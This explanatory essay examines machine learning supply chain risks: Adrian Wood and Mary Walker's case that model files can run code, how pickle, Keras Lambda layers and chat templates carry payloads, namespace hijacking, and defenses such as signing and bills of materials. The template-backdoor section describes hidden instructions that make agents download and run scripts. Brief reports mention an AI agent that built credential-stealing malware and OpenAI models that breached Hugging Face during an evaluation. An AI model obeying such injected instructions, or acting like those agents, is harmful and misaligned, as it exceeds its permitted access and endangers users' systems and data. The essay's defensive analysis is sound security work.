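# Adrian Wood's argument that machine learning supply chains are poorly secured, and the defenses proposed

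## What Wood and Walker argue

A machine learning model is mainly a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers to some task, such as picking out the names in a text. To use the weights, a program has to load them, arrange them into a working structure and pass data through it. When developers want to keep a trained model or share it, they save it as a model file. Many kinds of model file hold both the weights and instructions for rebuilding the structure.

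Few companies train every model they use. Their engineers download others from model hubs, public sites where people share models and datasets. The best known is Hugging Face. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the models there as repositories that hold configurations, weights, code and information for developers. Each model appears under a namespace, the name of the account or organisation that published it. A downloaded model enters the company's ML pipeline, the connected systems that fetch data and models, then train, test, store and deploy the models.

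A supply chain attack reaches its target through something the target obtains from others. In ordinary software, the attacker might upload a harmful package to npm or PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python code, and wait for a developer to install it. Adrian Wood and Mary Walker argue that attackers can use machine learning models in the same way, and that companies are much less prepared for harmful models than for harmful packages.

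### The researchers and their work

Wood and Walker were security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox when they presented this work in 2024. Wood belonged to its red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Walker worked in threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, and came to it from malware analysis and digital forensics. She knew nothing about machine learning when the project began, she said in ITSPmagazine's *Confused Learning*, a podcast recorded shortly before their best-known talk.

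Wood first set out the argument in March 2023 on his blog, 5stars217. He wrote that many models were programs, though people took them for "pure functions", which turn an input into an output and affect nothing else. He was forecasting harm more than reporting it, and admitted that he could not yet point to articles about well-known companies in trouble.

By August 2023 Wood had tried the idea on real companies, partly through bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses. He described the results in a long post on 5stars217 and in a talk at the AI Village of DEF CON 31, a hacker conference. Meanwhile, Wood's posts prompted Walker's team to search Hugging Face for malicious models, which led to Dropbox's analysis tool, *Bhakti*.

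*A cactus coup at the goldrush saloon* (Wood and Walker, 2024), a talk at the CactusCon conference in February 2024, combined Wood's attacks with Walker's methods for examining thousands of models. In March Wood published a post on the design of model hubs, and on 18 April he and Walker gave "Confused Learning" at Black Hat Asia in Singapore. According to Class Central's catalogue entry for the recording, *Confused Learning*, that talk also covered tools for analysing suspect models and strategies for finding malicious ones already in circulation.

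In June 2024, Wood discussed the subject again on The MLSecOps Podcast's *Practical Offensive and Adversarial ML for Red Teams* (2024), an episode hosted by a security vendor. That October, he released version 2.0.0 of his Offensive ML Playbook (2023), a catalogue of attack techniques for red teams. The playbook by then included a section on defense.

### The argument and its evidence

Put in order, the argument has four premises.

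1. Common model formats can carry programs.
2. Organisations nevertheless handle models as data.
3. So models escape the controls that organisations apply to software packages.
4. ML pipelines sit beside sensitive data and have wide access to it.

Wood and Walker conclude that models offer attackers a valuable route into a company, and that companies guard this route poorly. They use very different kinds of evidence, and offer less evidence for the later premises than for the first.

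Premise 1 is supported by documentation and by demonstrations that anyone competent can repeat. The developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, write in their security document that using an untrusted model "is equivalent to running untrusted code". In the ITSPmagazine interview, Wood agrees that a model's weights are just numbers, but explains that somebody has to package them so that another person's computer can load and run them, and that this packaging makes the model a program. His test models carried hidden code and still gave correct results. A later academic paper, *My model is malware to you* (2025), presents another way to turn TensorFlow models into malware, using the library's own functions.

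Wood told ITSPmagazine that the point applies to the "vast majority" of model types in daily use, though in his own posts he names formats, such as ONNX, that resist hidden code better. His argument holds even if the risky formats are not a majority, as long as they are common enough for a company to encounter them.

The evidence for premise 2 is mostly testimony. Wood had been running models since 2018 and realised only much later that they were full programs. Walker, asked whether organisations look at a model as an application, answered "I think we don't right now". *Malice in Chains*, a 2024 SecWest talk by researchers from the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, makes the same complaint in its abstract: people treat models as black boxes when they are essentially code. HiddenLayer sells protection against this problem, so its agreement is slightly weaker evidence than an outsider's would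 be.

Wood also interviewed what he calls "a good number" of ML engineers, who described much the same process. An engineer with a problem searches Hugging Face for a model that might solve it, skims the model card (the uploader's description), then downloads the model and builds it into the project. Engineers have little time and few easy tools for a closer look before they test whether the model does the job. Wood doesn't say how many engineers he interviewed or how he chose them. He also remarks that most software is like this, which somewhat weakens the contrast in premise 2, because hurried engineers adopt packages carelessly too.

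The misread alert is more revealing because it shows what a defender did during the attack. At one target, somebody noticed an early version of Wood's test program running inside the ML pipeline. The investigator wrote that the behavior "may be expected due to machine learning training" and asked the team to confirm that the user was training a model. Wood says nobody followed up. He adds that a routine upload of the program to a malware-checking service would have identified it as a known remote-control tool.

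The attack triggered an alert, but the investigator misinterpreted it. The mistake was understandable. An older version of TensorFlow's security document lists reading and writing files, sending data over the network and starting further processes as things the software may do when it runs a model, and an intruder's program does the same things. Even an investigator who knew that models are programs could have made this mistake, so the episode shows how well an attack blends into a training environment at least as much as it shows people mistaking models for data. The evidence is also limited to the attacker's account of one alert at an unnamed company.

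On premise 3, Wood compares models with packages. He told ITSPmagazine that most companies have learned to stop developers from pulling code straight from npm or PyPI. They route downloads through an internal registry, a company-run store such as JFrog's Artifactory or Sonatype's Nexus. In August 2023 he wrote that those two products did not protect companies against malicious models the way they did against malicious packages. That was an experienced attacker's judgment of the market at the time, and the products may have changed since.

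He was equally pessimistic about record-keeping. To notice that somebody has tampered with a model, a company needs to know where each version came from and which experiments produced it. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components, would hold much of this information, but in 2024 Wood called the concept "very new" and noted that most organisations had yet to master bills of materials for ordinary software. He thought companies with European customers had a head start. They may have to retrain a model when a customer asks them to remove personal data, so they should already be tracking which data went into which model.

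Academic work gives premise 3 some independent support. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* reports that requests, a Python package on which many projects depend, has 14 direct and indirect dependencies, while Hugging Face's transformers library has 305. An attacker could enter through any of them. The paper also finds that developers often permanently enable a setting that lets model-loading code fetch and run code from elsewhere. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn et al. (2025) argue that open models carry significant supply chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them.

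Some controls did exist. Wood noted in his August 2023 post that Hugging Face scanned uploads for malware and inspected pickle files, a Python format that can run code on the computer that loads it. He had no good data on how well the scanning worked, but it had not stopped his own test models, and he rated the chance of detection as low both on the hub and inside the companies.

Premise 4 follows largely from what pipelines are for. A company trains on its private data because that data gives it an advantage over competitors, so the training systems must be able to read it. In *You sound … confused, anyways*, the slides for his DEF CON talk, Wood notes that this data usually has the company's highest sensitivity classification, and that an intruder who reads it from inside the pipeline looks normal. Walker described these environments as "scrappy" and built for speed, with access to the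 large stores where companies pool their data.

A training job usually has write access as well as read access, because it has to save its result to the internal store of models. Wood used such access to alter an existing language model so that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia. He had expected this to be hard but found it easy. Walker pointed out that companies sometimes change their models on purpose, so even with a complete log of changes, defenders still have to work out which ones nobody intended.

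Others have confirmed parts of this. IBM's X-Force Red, another red team, cites the Black Hat Asia talk and covers the next stage of an attack, extracting sensitive data from models and company data stores through MLOps platforms, the software that runs ML pipelines. It also cites Nitesh Surana of the security company Trend Micro, who found that parts of Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning service wrote credentials to logs in plain text. Five days after Black Hat Asia, *Adversaries sometimes compute gradients* (5stars217, 2024) described criminals who broke into ML systems to mine cryptocurrency on their powerful processors and mostly ignored the models and data within reach.

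The most direct evidence for the conclusion is that Wood's attacks succeeded. The CactusCon abstract mentions compromises at some of the largest companies in the world, and the August 2023 post mentions "a number of great bounties pending disclosure". Bounties are stronger evidence than his word alone, because companies paid for the reports. But Wood published neither the number of bounties nor the companies' names. He also describes his approach as scattergun. He aimed several techniques at a wide variety of targets more or less at once, and he does not say how many attempts failed. One practitioner's experiences establish that the route worked against some large companies in 2023, but not what share of companies would have stopped it.

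### Objections

Wood was not the first to say that models are programs. A copy of TensorFlow's warning, in a software package dated November 2019, states that its models are programs and that users should always run untrusted ones in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. The developers of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, give the same advice. On this view, the software has no flaw to fix, and the problem is that users have not read the documentation.

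Wood accepts most of this. In his first post he cites the TensorFlow warning and says that the behavior is by design and is not a security vulnerability. He objects to what happens afterwards, and the objection supports his argument there. TensorFlow's developers do not treat harm from an untrusted model as a vulnerability in their software, so they will not issue a fix for it, and the company that loads the file is solely responsible for protecting itself. If that company's engineers choose models the way Wood's interviewees did, the warning protects nobody. The objection does show that the problem is not new. As Wood himself said, security conferences had heard about the dangers of pickle for more than 15 years by 2024.

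Wood himself raised a second doubt, about how many real attackers there were. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, March 2024), he suggested that many of the malicious uploads then on Hugging Face came from bounty hunters and red teamers. He had recognised some of his own test code in articles announcing the discovery of malicious models. Counts of such uploads from that period therefore overstate the criminal threat, perhaps by a lot. Wood replied that unscrupulous people would target accounts that already had users and replace their models, as had happened with popular npm packages.

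Events since then have partly supported him, though not quite in the way he predicted. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. It was downloaded more than 200,000 times and ranked among the site's top trending repositories before Hugging Face removed it in May 2026. Its aim was plainly criminal, since it delivered a program that steals information from Windows computers. But the harmful code was in a separate script alongside the model, so the case is little evidence for or against premise 1. It does support Walker's remark in Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* (2024) that models from unknown uploaders can suddenly become popular on the hub and that people do not always stick to trusted ones.

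### What they recommend

The advice is scattered over two years of posts and interviews, and most of it is Wood's.

- Prefer safer file formats. Wood named ONNX and TFLite in March 2023 and praised safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them, a year later. He doubted that most companies would ban the riskier formats, because engineers would fight for exceptions.
- Scan models for malicious code. Wood supports this, though in 2023 he thought that companies handled too many models to take each one apart. Walker built a tool for the job.
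- Pin hashes and sign models, so that a file loads only if its cryptographic fingerprint matches a recorded one and a signature shows who vouched for it (Wood, March 2023).
- Keep bills of materials. Wood wanted security teams to use them to catch, for example, a new model version that no recorded experiment explains.
- Run models in a sandbox or behind network controls (Wood, in March 2023 and again in Dark Reading).
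- Bring models in through an internal registry, as companies do with packages, and find out where staff get them now (Wood, April 2024).
- Register the company's own name on the hubs before someone else does (Wood, April 2024).
- Log what happens in the ML environment, write an incident response plan and rehearse it in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined attack. Both researchers gave this advice to MySecurity TV (2024) at Black Hat Asia.

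In the March 2024 post, Wood called both safetensors and scanning "awesome" but argued that the design of the hubs matters more, because a malicious model does no harm until someone runs it. His attacks were practical because he could easily pose as a known company on Hugging Face. Employees even asked to join the organisation pages he had registered in their company's name. He wanted the hub to require a matching company email address from anyone who creates an organisation, send invitations in the name of the user who issued them, check for names that nearly match popular ones, and require a second login factor for widely used repositories.

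## When a model file is a program

Whether a downloaded model can run code depends on what arrives along with its weights. Four kinds of content may travel together:

- The weights themselves.
- A description of the architecture, meaning which layers of calculation the model has and how they connect.
- Code, usually Python, for loading or running a model that does something the standard libraries don't cover.
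- Text templates, which put a conversation into the exact form that a language model saw in training.

File formats store these parts differently, so Wood and Walker's first premise, that common model formats can carry programs, is true of only some formats.

### Pickle, Keras and safetensors

Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into a file, and deserialization loads it back. Pickle, Python's general format for this, can store almost any Python object, because a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding one. Some instructions create simple values, such as a number or a list, and others import a function by name and call it. A genuine model file might call a function that reads an array of weights. But Python does not check whether the function has anything to do with models, so the file's author can instead name one that runs commands on the computer. As Kellas,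 Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL*, Python follows these instructions while loading the file, before anyone has used the model.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has the same problem for a different reason. Its current file format describes the architecture in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, but Lambda layers let a developer add a small custom calculation to a model, such as squaring the inputs. Keras saves that calculation as compiled Python code, which can do anything that Python can. JFrog's *Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* warns that the code runs when someone loads the model. Wood used Lambda layers for his first demonstration. He wrote on 5stars217 that developers mostly use them for quick experiments and seldom in models they publish, so finding one in a downloaded model is a reason to inspect it more closely.

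Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format with no instructions in it. The loader reads a safetensors file in three steps:

1. The first eight bytes hold a single whole number, the length of the header.
2. The header is JSON text. For each array it gives a name, the type of number, the shape, and the range of bytes that the array occupies in the rest of the file.
3. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

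Suppose a model has one array of weights, two rows by two columns, made of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the array takes 4 × 4 = 16 bytes. Its range therefore runs from 0 to 16, counted from the end of the header:

```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

This header is 62 bytes long, and the whole file is 8 + 62 + 16 = 86 bytes. A second array of two such numbers would occupy bytes 16 to 24. Nothing in the format can make the loader call a function. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file whose declared arrays do not fill it exactly. An attacker therefore cannot append a program. An attacker could still disguise a program as weights, but another program would have to extract and start it.

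Safetensors is safe because it stores only the weights, so the user has to get the architecture from somewhere else. A standard library contains the popular architectures, but for an unusual one the user may have to download code from the same stranger who supplied the weights. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that in this case a weights-only file merely shifts the trust problem to the code.

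### How much pickle remains

Wood's claim that the "vast majority" of model types in daily use are programs looks too strong if only pickle files are counted. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. These repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. More than 400 million of those came from repositories that offered only pickle. About 1.7 billion came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the counts do not show which file users loaded.

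PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has a restricted loader for pickle files that blocks calls to any function not on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories against that list and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that needed a blocked function. Users had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the previous month.

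One of the affected models picks out names in English text and has over a million downloads. The documented way to load it is with a library called flair, whose developers have switched off PyTorch's restricted loader so that their models work. A user who follows the documentation gets no protection from the loader and may never find out.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, replaces the single approved list with one for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which objects a genuine model of that kind contains, then writes a policy that lists what a file may import and what it may call. A modified Python pickle module enforces the policy during loading. If an import is outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the placeholder is used. Genuine models often contain training records that nobody needs later, and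 the placeholders let those models load anyway.

The researchers tested both loaders on 252 benign and 84 malicious models.

| Loader | Malicious models blocked | Benign models loaded |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 157 of 252 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 201 of 252 (79.8%) |

All 95 benign models that PyTorch's loader refused came from four libraries. Two of those libraries are versions of YOLO, which recognises objects in images, and YOLO models also account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. The test set contains 63 YOLO models, so a company that uses none would probably see far fewer refusals from either loader.

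The perfect score against malicious models came on a fairly easy test. Other researchers' scanners had already found 82 of the 84 on Hugging Face, and every one called functions that no genuine model needs. An attacker who knew the policy might try to do harm with the functions it permits. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but cannot rule one out. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis worked. Speed is not an obstacle, since writing a policy took a median of 14 seconds and enforcing it slowed loading by about 2%.

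### What the safe settings guarantee

PyTorch and Keras now both default to their safer setting. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that the restricted loader would be the default from version 2.6, after warnings that began in version 2.4. But PyTorch's current manual page, *torch.load*, still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

According to *Serialization semantics*, PyTorch's restricted loader does not stop files designed to crash or overload a program, and a file might still corrupt the computer's memory. The memory risk was confirmed in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code even with the restricted loader on. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

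In TensorFlow, the Keras function *tf.keras.models.load_model* has a "safe mode", on by default, that blocks the code in Lambda layers. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it, and three flaws in Skops, a Hugging Face library for sharing models made with scikit-learn. All six let a model file run code. Most of the attacks did not need pickle. The JSON in the file named Python objects for the library to rebuild, and the library did not check the names strictly enough. One of the Keras flaws was simpler. When a user loaded a model in an older format, Keras ignored the safe setting without warning.

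The maintainers fixed all six, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode as a security boundary. Another flaw followed in July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that some functions in Keras 3.14.0 treated an unspecified safe setting as if the user had turned it off.

Safetensors and Keras files both contain JSON, so JSON alone does not make a format safe or unsafe. The JSON header in a safetensors file can describe only arrays, but a Keras file's JSON can describe Python objects, and the loader has to check every extra thing a format can describe.

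Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and their results complicate the second premise, that organisations handle models as data. They showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one.

| Script | Average comfort | Worried that the model could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
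| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted loader off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, restricted loader on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

With Keras's safe mode off, 83% of the respondents recognised that a model might run code. The survey listed security as a possible worry, which may have prompted some of them, and 17% worked mainly in cybersecurity. Still, their answers fit poorly with Wood's picture of engineers who don't realise that models are programs. The bigger problem seems to be how much a reassuring name calms people. Most of the worry disappeared when the script turned on a setting called "safe", although the same researchers had broken that setting. PyTorch's option has a more modest name, `weights_only`, and it reassured people less. Of the 53, 39 said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads.

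Premise 2 is therefore more plausible as the weaker claim that many practitioners know a model can be a program but trust the setting or the hub to have dealt with the risk.

### Code that comes with the model

A repository can use safetensors for its weights and still include Python files. Hugging Face's libraries run these files only if the user enables `trust_remote_code`, a setting developers often leave on permanently.

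In November 2026, an AI agent used this route in 13 repositories posing as language models, according to JFrog research reported in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials. If a user had consented to running the repository's code, these files ran before the library read any weights, so a ban on pickle would not have stopped them. One repository contained no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

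Consent also protects users only if the software asks for it at the right moment. In July 2026 the security company Zafran published flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. According to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in a later one. If the loading step found code that the check had missed, that code ran without the user's consent. One of the flaws depended on a repository changing in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Hugging Face had already released a fix on 1 May that moved the check into the loading step.

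Zafran compared these flaws with the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began in its dataset processing. It argued that in both cases software treated a repository's contents as passive data when they could end up running as code. This is good evidence for premise 2, and it concerns the people who write the loading software as well as the engineers who use it.

### Chat templates

A language model reads its input as one continuous text, so a chat template marks which parts came from the user and which from the model. Most templates are small programs in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and they run each time the model answers. GGUF, a popular format for running compressed language models on ordinary computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

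A template is a program, but it can do much less than a pickle file. Common GGUF software such as llama.cpp runs templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. A flaw in a related package, llama-cpp-python, once let templates run code on the computer, but a sandbox solves that problem. A template can always add text to the prompt without the user seeing it.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured the harm this can do. Without changing the weights, they altered templates so that a trigger phrase in the user's message added hidden instructions. Across 18 models and four programs for running them, the trigger cut the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, the models performed as well as before. Other hidden instructions made models include web addresses chosen by the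 attacker more than 80% of the time. The attack works because the models follow instructions, so it may work better on models that follow them well.

Real attacks followed in November 2026. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

One account hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control, in two files after the end of the model data, where GGUF software ignores it. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract the trojan and start it. The account uploaded the files with clean templates and swapped in the harmful ones two to four days later. The other account targeted AI agents, models that can use tools such as a command line. Its templates inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script when the user's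 message contained a common phrase.

Neither attack could succeed by itself. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that loading the file did not start the trojan; a person had to run the command. The attack on agents worked only if the model followed the instructions and the agent had permission to carry them out. A company that limits what its agents may do would have blocked this attack even if it knew nothing about templates.

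The attacks were also rare. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, so the five malicious ones were about one in 45,000. There may have been more than five, because a scan finds only what its author designed it to find. Düzgün's headline gives more than 2,400 victims, but that is the number of downloads, and nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, though KIberblick found a copy of one file still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

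Safetensors does not solve this problem, because models in that format carry the same kind of template in a separate file. *From discovery to large scale validation*, by Fogel and Cohen's company, Pillar Security, notes that anyone who reads a template can spot the added logic. But hardly anyone treats templates as code worth reviewing.

### Poisoned weights

The attacks so far rely on instructions that a program runs, whether that program is Python, a template engine or an agent's command line. An attacker can also poison a model by changing its weights so that it gives wrong answers. Wood demonstrated both kinds, the second with the model that named Sydney as Australia's capital.

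A safe format stops only the first kind. Suppose the four weights in the 86-byte file above are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker changes the 3 to a 7. The header is still correct, the array still fills bytes 0 to 16, and the loader accepts the file because 7 is as valid a number as 3. PickleBall would not detect the change either, and Kellas and colleagues explicitly leave altered weights out of its scope. The harm comes later, when somebody relies on the model's answers. To catch the change, a company needs either a trustworthy record of the original file or a test that happens to include a question the change affects, such as one about the capital of Australia.

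## Establishing where a model came from

To catch a poisoned weight, a company needs a trustworthy record of the original file. That record has to settle three separate questions:

- Identity: who published this file? Hubs can verify accounts, and publishers can sign their models.
- Integrity: has the file changed since then? A company can pin the file's hash or check the publisher's signature.
- Provenance: what did the publisher make the model from, and how? An AI bill of materials records this.

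Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A file can be unaltered since a criminal uploaded it, and a well-known laboratory can publish a model without disclosing its training data.

### Impostor organisations

Wood called impersonating an organisation the most effective way he had found to get malicious models in front of people. In March 2024, 5stars217 reported that any Hugging Face user could create an organisation under any unused name and invite a company's staff to join. The invitation came from Hugging Face, so it looked official.

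Wood told Dark Reading that some employees asked to join without having been invited because they wanted to upload models. As administrator, he could let them upload their files and then alter them, and their colleagues would have had good reason to trust those models. Wood also told ITSPmagazine that he had registered the name of Dropbox, his own employer.

Hugging Face has since adopted parts of what Wood proposed. An organisation can now register its email domain, and Hugging Face staff review the claim before a "verified" badge appears. But this review happens after the organisation is created. In the forum thread *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF described a new organisation that was still waiting for review. An impostor can therefore still create a page, and visitors have to notice that the badge is missing.

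Genuine owners can recover a name if they look for it. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, asked other developers of the Debian operating system who controlled Debian's page on the Hugging Face hub. Hugging Face later transferred the name to the project, and a user with a debian.org address joined automatically.

Wood also wanted a compulsory second login factor for widely used repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, organisations on paid plans can require their members to use one, so the choice remains with the owner. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) reports that, since June 2026, automated build systems can publish models without a stored access token, which leaves attackers one less credential to steal.

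Hugging Face does not appear to have adopted two of Wood's other proposals, clearer invitations and a check for names that nearly match popular ones. Such a check usually counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. It would catch a "1" in place of an "l", which look alike in the hub's font. It would probably have missed Open-OSS, the account that imitated OpenAI in May 2026, because turning "Open-OSS" into "OpenAI" takes four changes. Flagging every name within four changes of a popular one would also flag many honest names.

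### Abandoned names

Developers usually fetch a Hugging Face model by a two-part name, the author followed by the model. In 2025 Unit 42 found that when an author deleted their account, the author's name became available again. Anyone could register it, upload a different model under the same two-part name and wait for existing software to download it.

After a simple deletion, software that depends on the model stops working, so somebody may investigate. A company takeover is more dangerous. The buyer may move the models to its own account and delete the old account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect breaks and downloads switch to the attacker's model without interruption.

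Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud platforms that offer customers a catalogue of models. Both catalogues included models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each platform, the researchers registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model with hidden code, which gave them access to the environment that ran the model. On Google's platform, this was a container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they gained the endpoint's permissions, which gave them an initial foothold in the customer's cloud environment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register.

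Google's catalogue had marked the abandoned models with a green tick. The tick meant Google had verified that the model could run on Vertex AI, but it did not show who controlled the name.

Unit 42 reported model namespace reuse to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* says that Unit 42 also contacted Microsoft and Hugging Face, but reports no change by either. After discussing the problem with the vendors, Unit 42 concluded that "its risk still exists".

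Google later fixed a similar mistake in its own software. VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison* describes how Google's Python library for Vertex AI chose predictable names for the storage that held uploaded models and did not check who owned that storage. An attacker with no access to the customer's project could have replaced a model during upload. Google released the permanent fix in April 2026.

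### Takeovers of popular models

In 2024, Wood predicted that real criminals would take over models that already had users. Attackers have continued to do this with ordinary software packages. Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) describes the 2025 Shai-Hulud attack, which compromised a few widely used packages and reached thousands of other projects through routine updates.

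The people behind Open-OSS faked a following instead. Their repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, so the download count is poor evidence of how many people ran the malware. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical malicious scripts in six repositories under another account, most of them named after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

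Hugging Face came closer to Wood's scenario in July 2026, when an intruder reached its internal systems and obtained credentials that its services used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said its own models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation with reduced safeguards. If the intruder had replaced a popular model, anyone who downloaded it by name alone would have received the replacement.

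### Hash pinning

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common choice. If an attacker changes one weight from 3 to 7 in the 86-byte safetensors file described earlier, the fingerprint changes completely. SHA-256 is also designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. To pin a model's hash, a company records the fingerprint when it approves the model, and its software then rejects any file that doesn't match.

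On Hugging Face, a developer can pin a commit, which is a saved version of the whole repository with its own hash. Unit 42 recommends pinning in case someone else takes over an abandoned name, because pinned software will not load the new owner's model. Pinning would also have protected anyone who had approved the clean GGUF files of November 2026 before the uploader swapped in harmful templates.

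Pinning has two drawbacks. It preserves whatever the company first approved, even if that was malicious, and somebody has to review and approve every genuine update. An engineer who accepts each new hash without checking the update gets no protection from pinning.

### Model signing

Pinning helps only a company that already has a version it trusts. A publisher can use a signature to vouch for a version that the company has never seen. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explore in their ICML paper how publishers could sign models with Sigstore, a system built for open-source software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for signing models in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) say in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it handles models of any format and size.

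CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains the procedure:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, including configuration files as well as weights.
2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and releases the signature alongside the model.
4. The user's software checks that the signer is on the company's list of trusted publishers and that the signature fits the manifest.
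5. The software hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. If any file differs, it rejects the model.

If an attacker changes one weight, the file no longer matches the manifest and step 5 fails. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the old signature no longer matches it and step 4 fails. The attacker can still sign the new manifest under another name, and that signature will be valid. Only a user who has specified whose signature to expect will catch this, so the checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected identity as an input.

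Publishers have traditionally signed with a secret key that they keep for years, and anyone who steals it can sign anything. Sigstore avoids this with short-lived certificates. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore ties each signature to a login with an identity provider and records the signature in a public log. CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as early as possible and users to check the signature just before loading, because an insider could alter the model in between.

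NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's hub for data science, has tested automatic signing. There seems to be no count of signed models across the hubs, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) states that open hubs rarely apply signatures to a complete release. Ordinary code offers a rough comparison. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 code changes and found valid signatures on 33%, although developers have had signing tools for code much longer than for models.

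*Conjunctive Poisoning* tested the common practice of signing a model's weights but not its chat template or other supporting files. This lets an attacker alter the template without invalidating any signature. The researchers did not test signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs, but they argue that this would prevent the attack.

Compression causes a different problem, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a "verifiability gap". Many people run quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to take up less space. If each of the four weights in the 86-byte file shrinks from 32 bits to 8, the array shrinks from 16 bytes to 4 and the hash changes, even though nobody has tampered with the file. The original publisher's signature cannot be used to verify the smaller file, so whoever made that file has to sign it, and the user has to trust that person too.

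### AI bills of materials

A model can have a valid signature even if its origins are unknown. An AI bill of materials addresses this by listing what went into the model. CycloneDX, a widely used format and international standard (ECMA-424), can record a model's architecture, training datasets, any earlier models it derives from, test results and known limitations. Both CycloneDX and its main alternative, SPDX, began as formats for ordinary software.

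The lists are most useful when something goes wrong. If researchers discover that a public dataset is poisoned, a company with complete bills of materials can search them for every model trained on that data, a use that Maruseac (2025) described in the abstract of a conference talk. Without them, the company would have to ask each team and rely on people's memories.

The site a model is downloaded from often lacks information about where the model came from. Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, studied 760,460 models because so little was known about how they derive from one another. In May 2026, Hugging Face made some of these relationships easier to see by letting users hide all derived models and browse only the originals.

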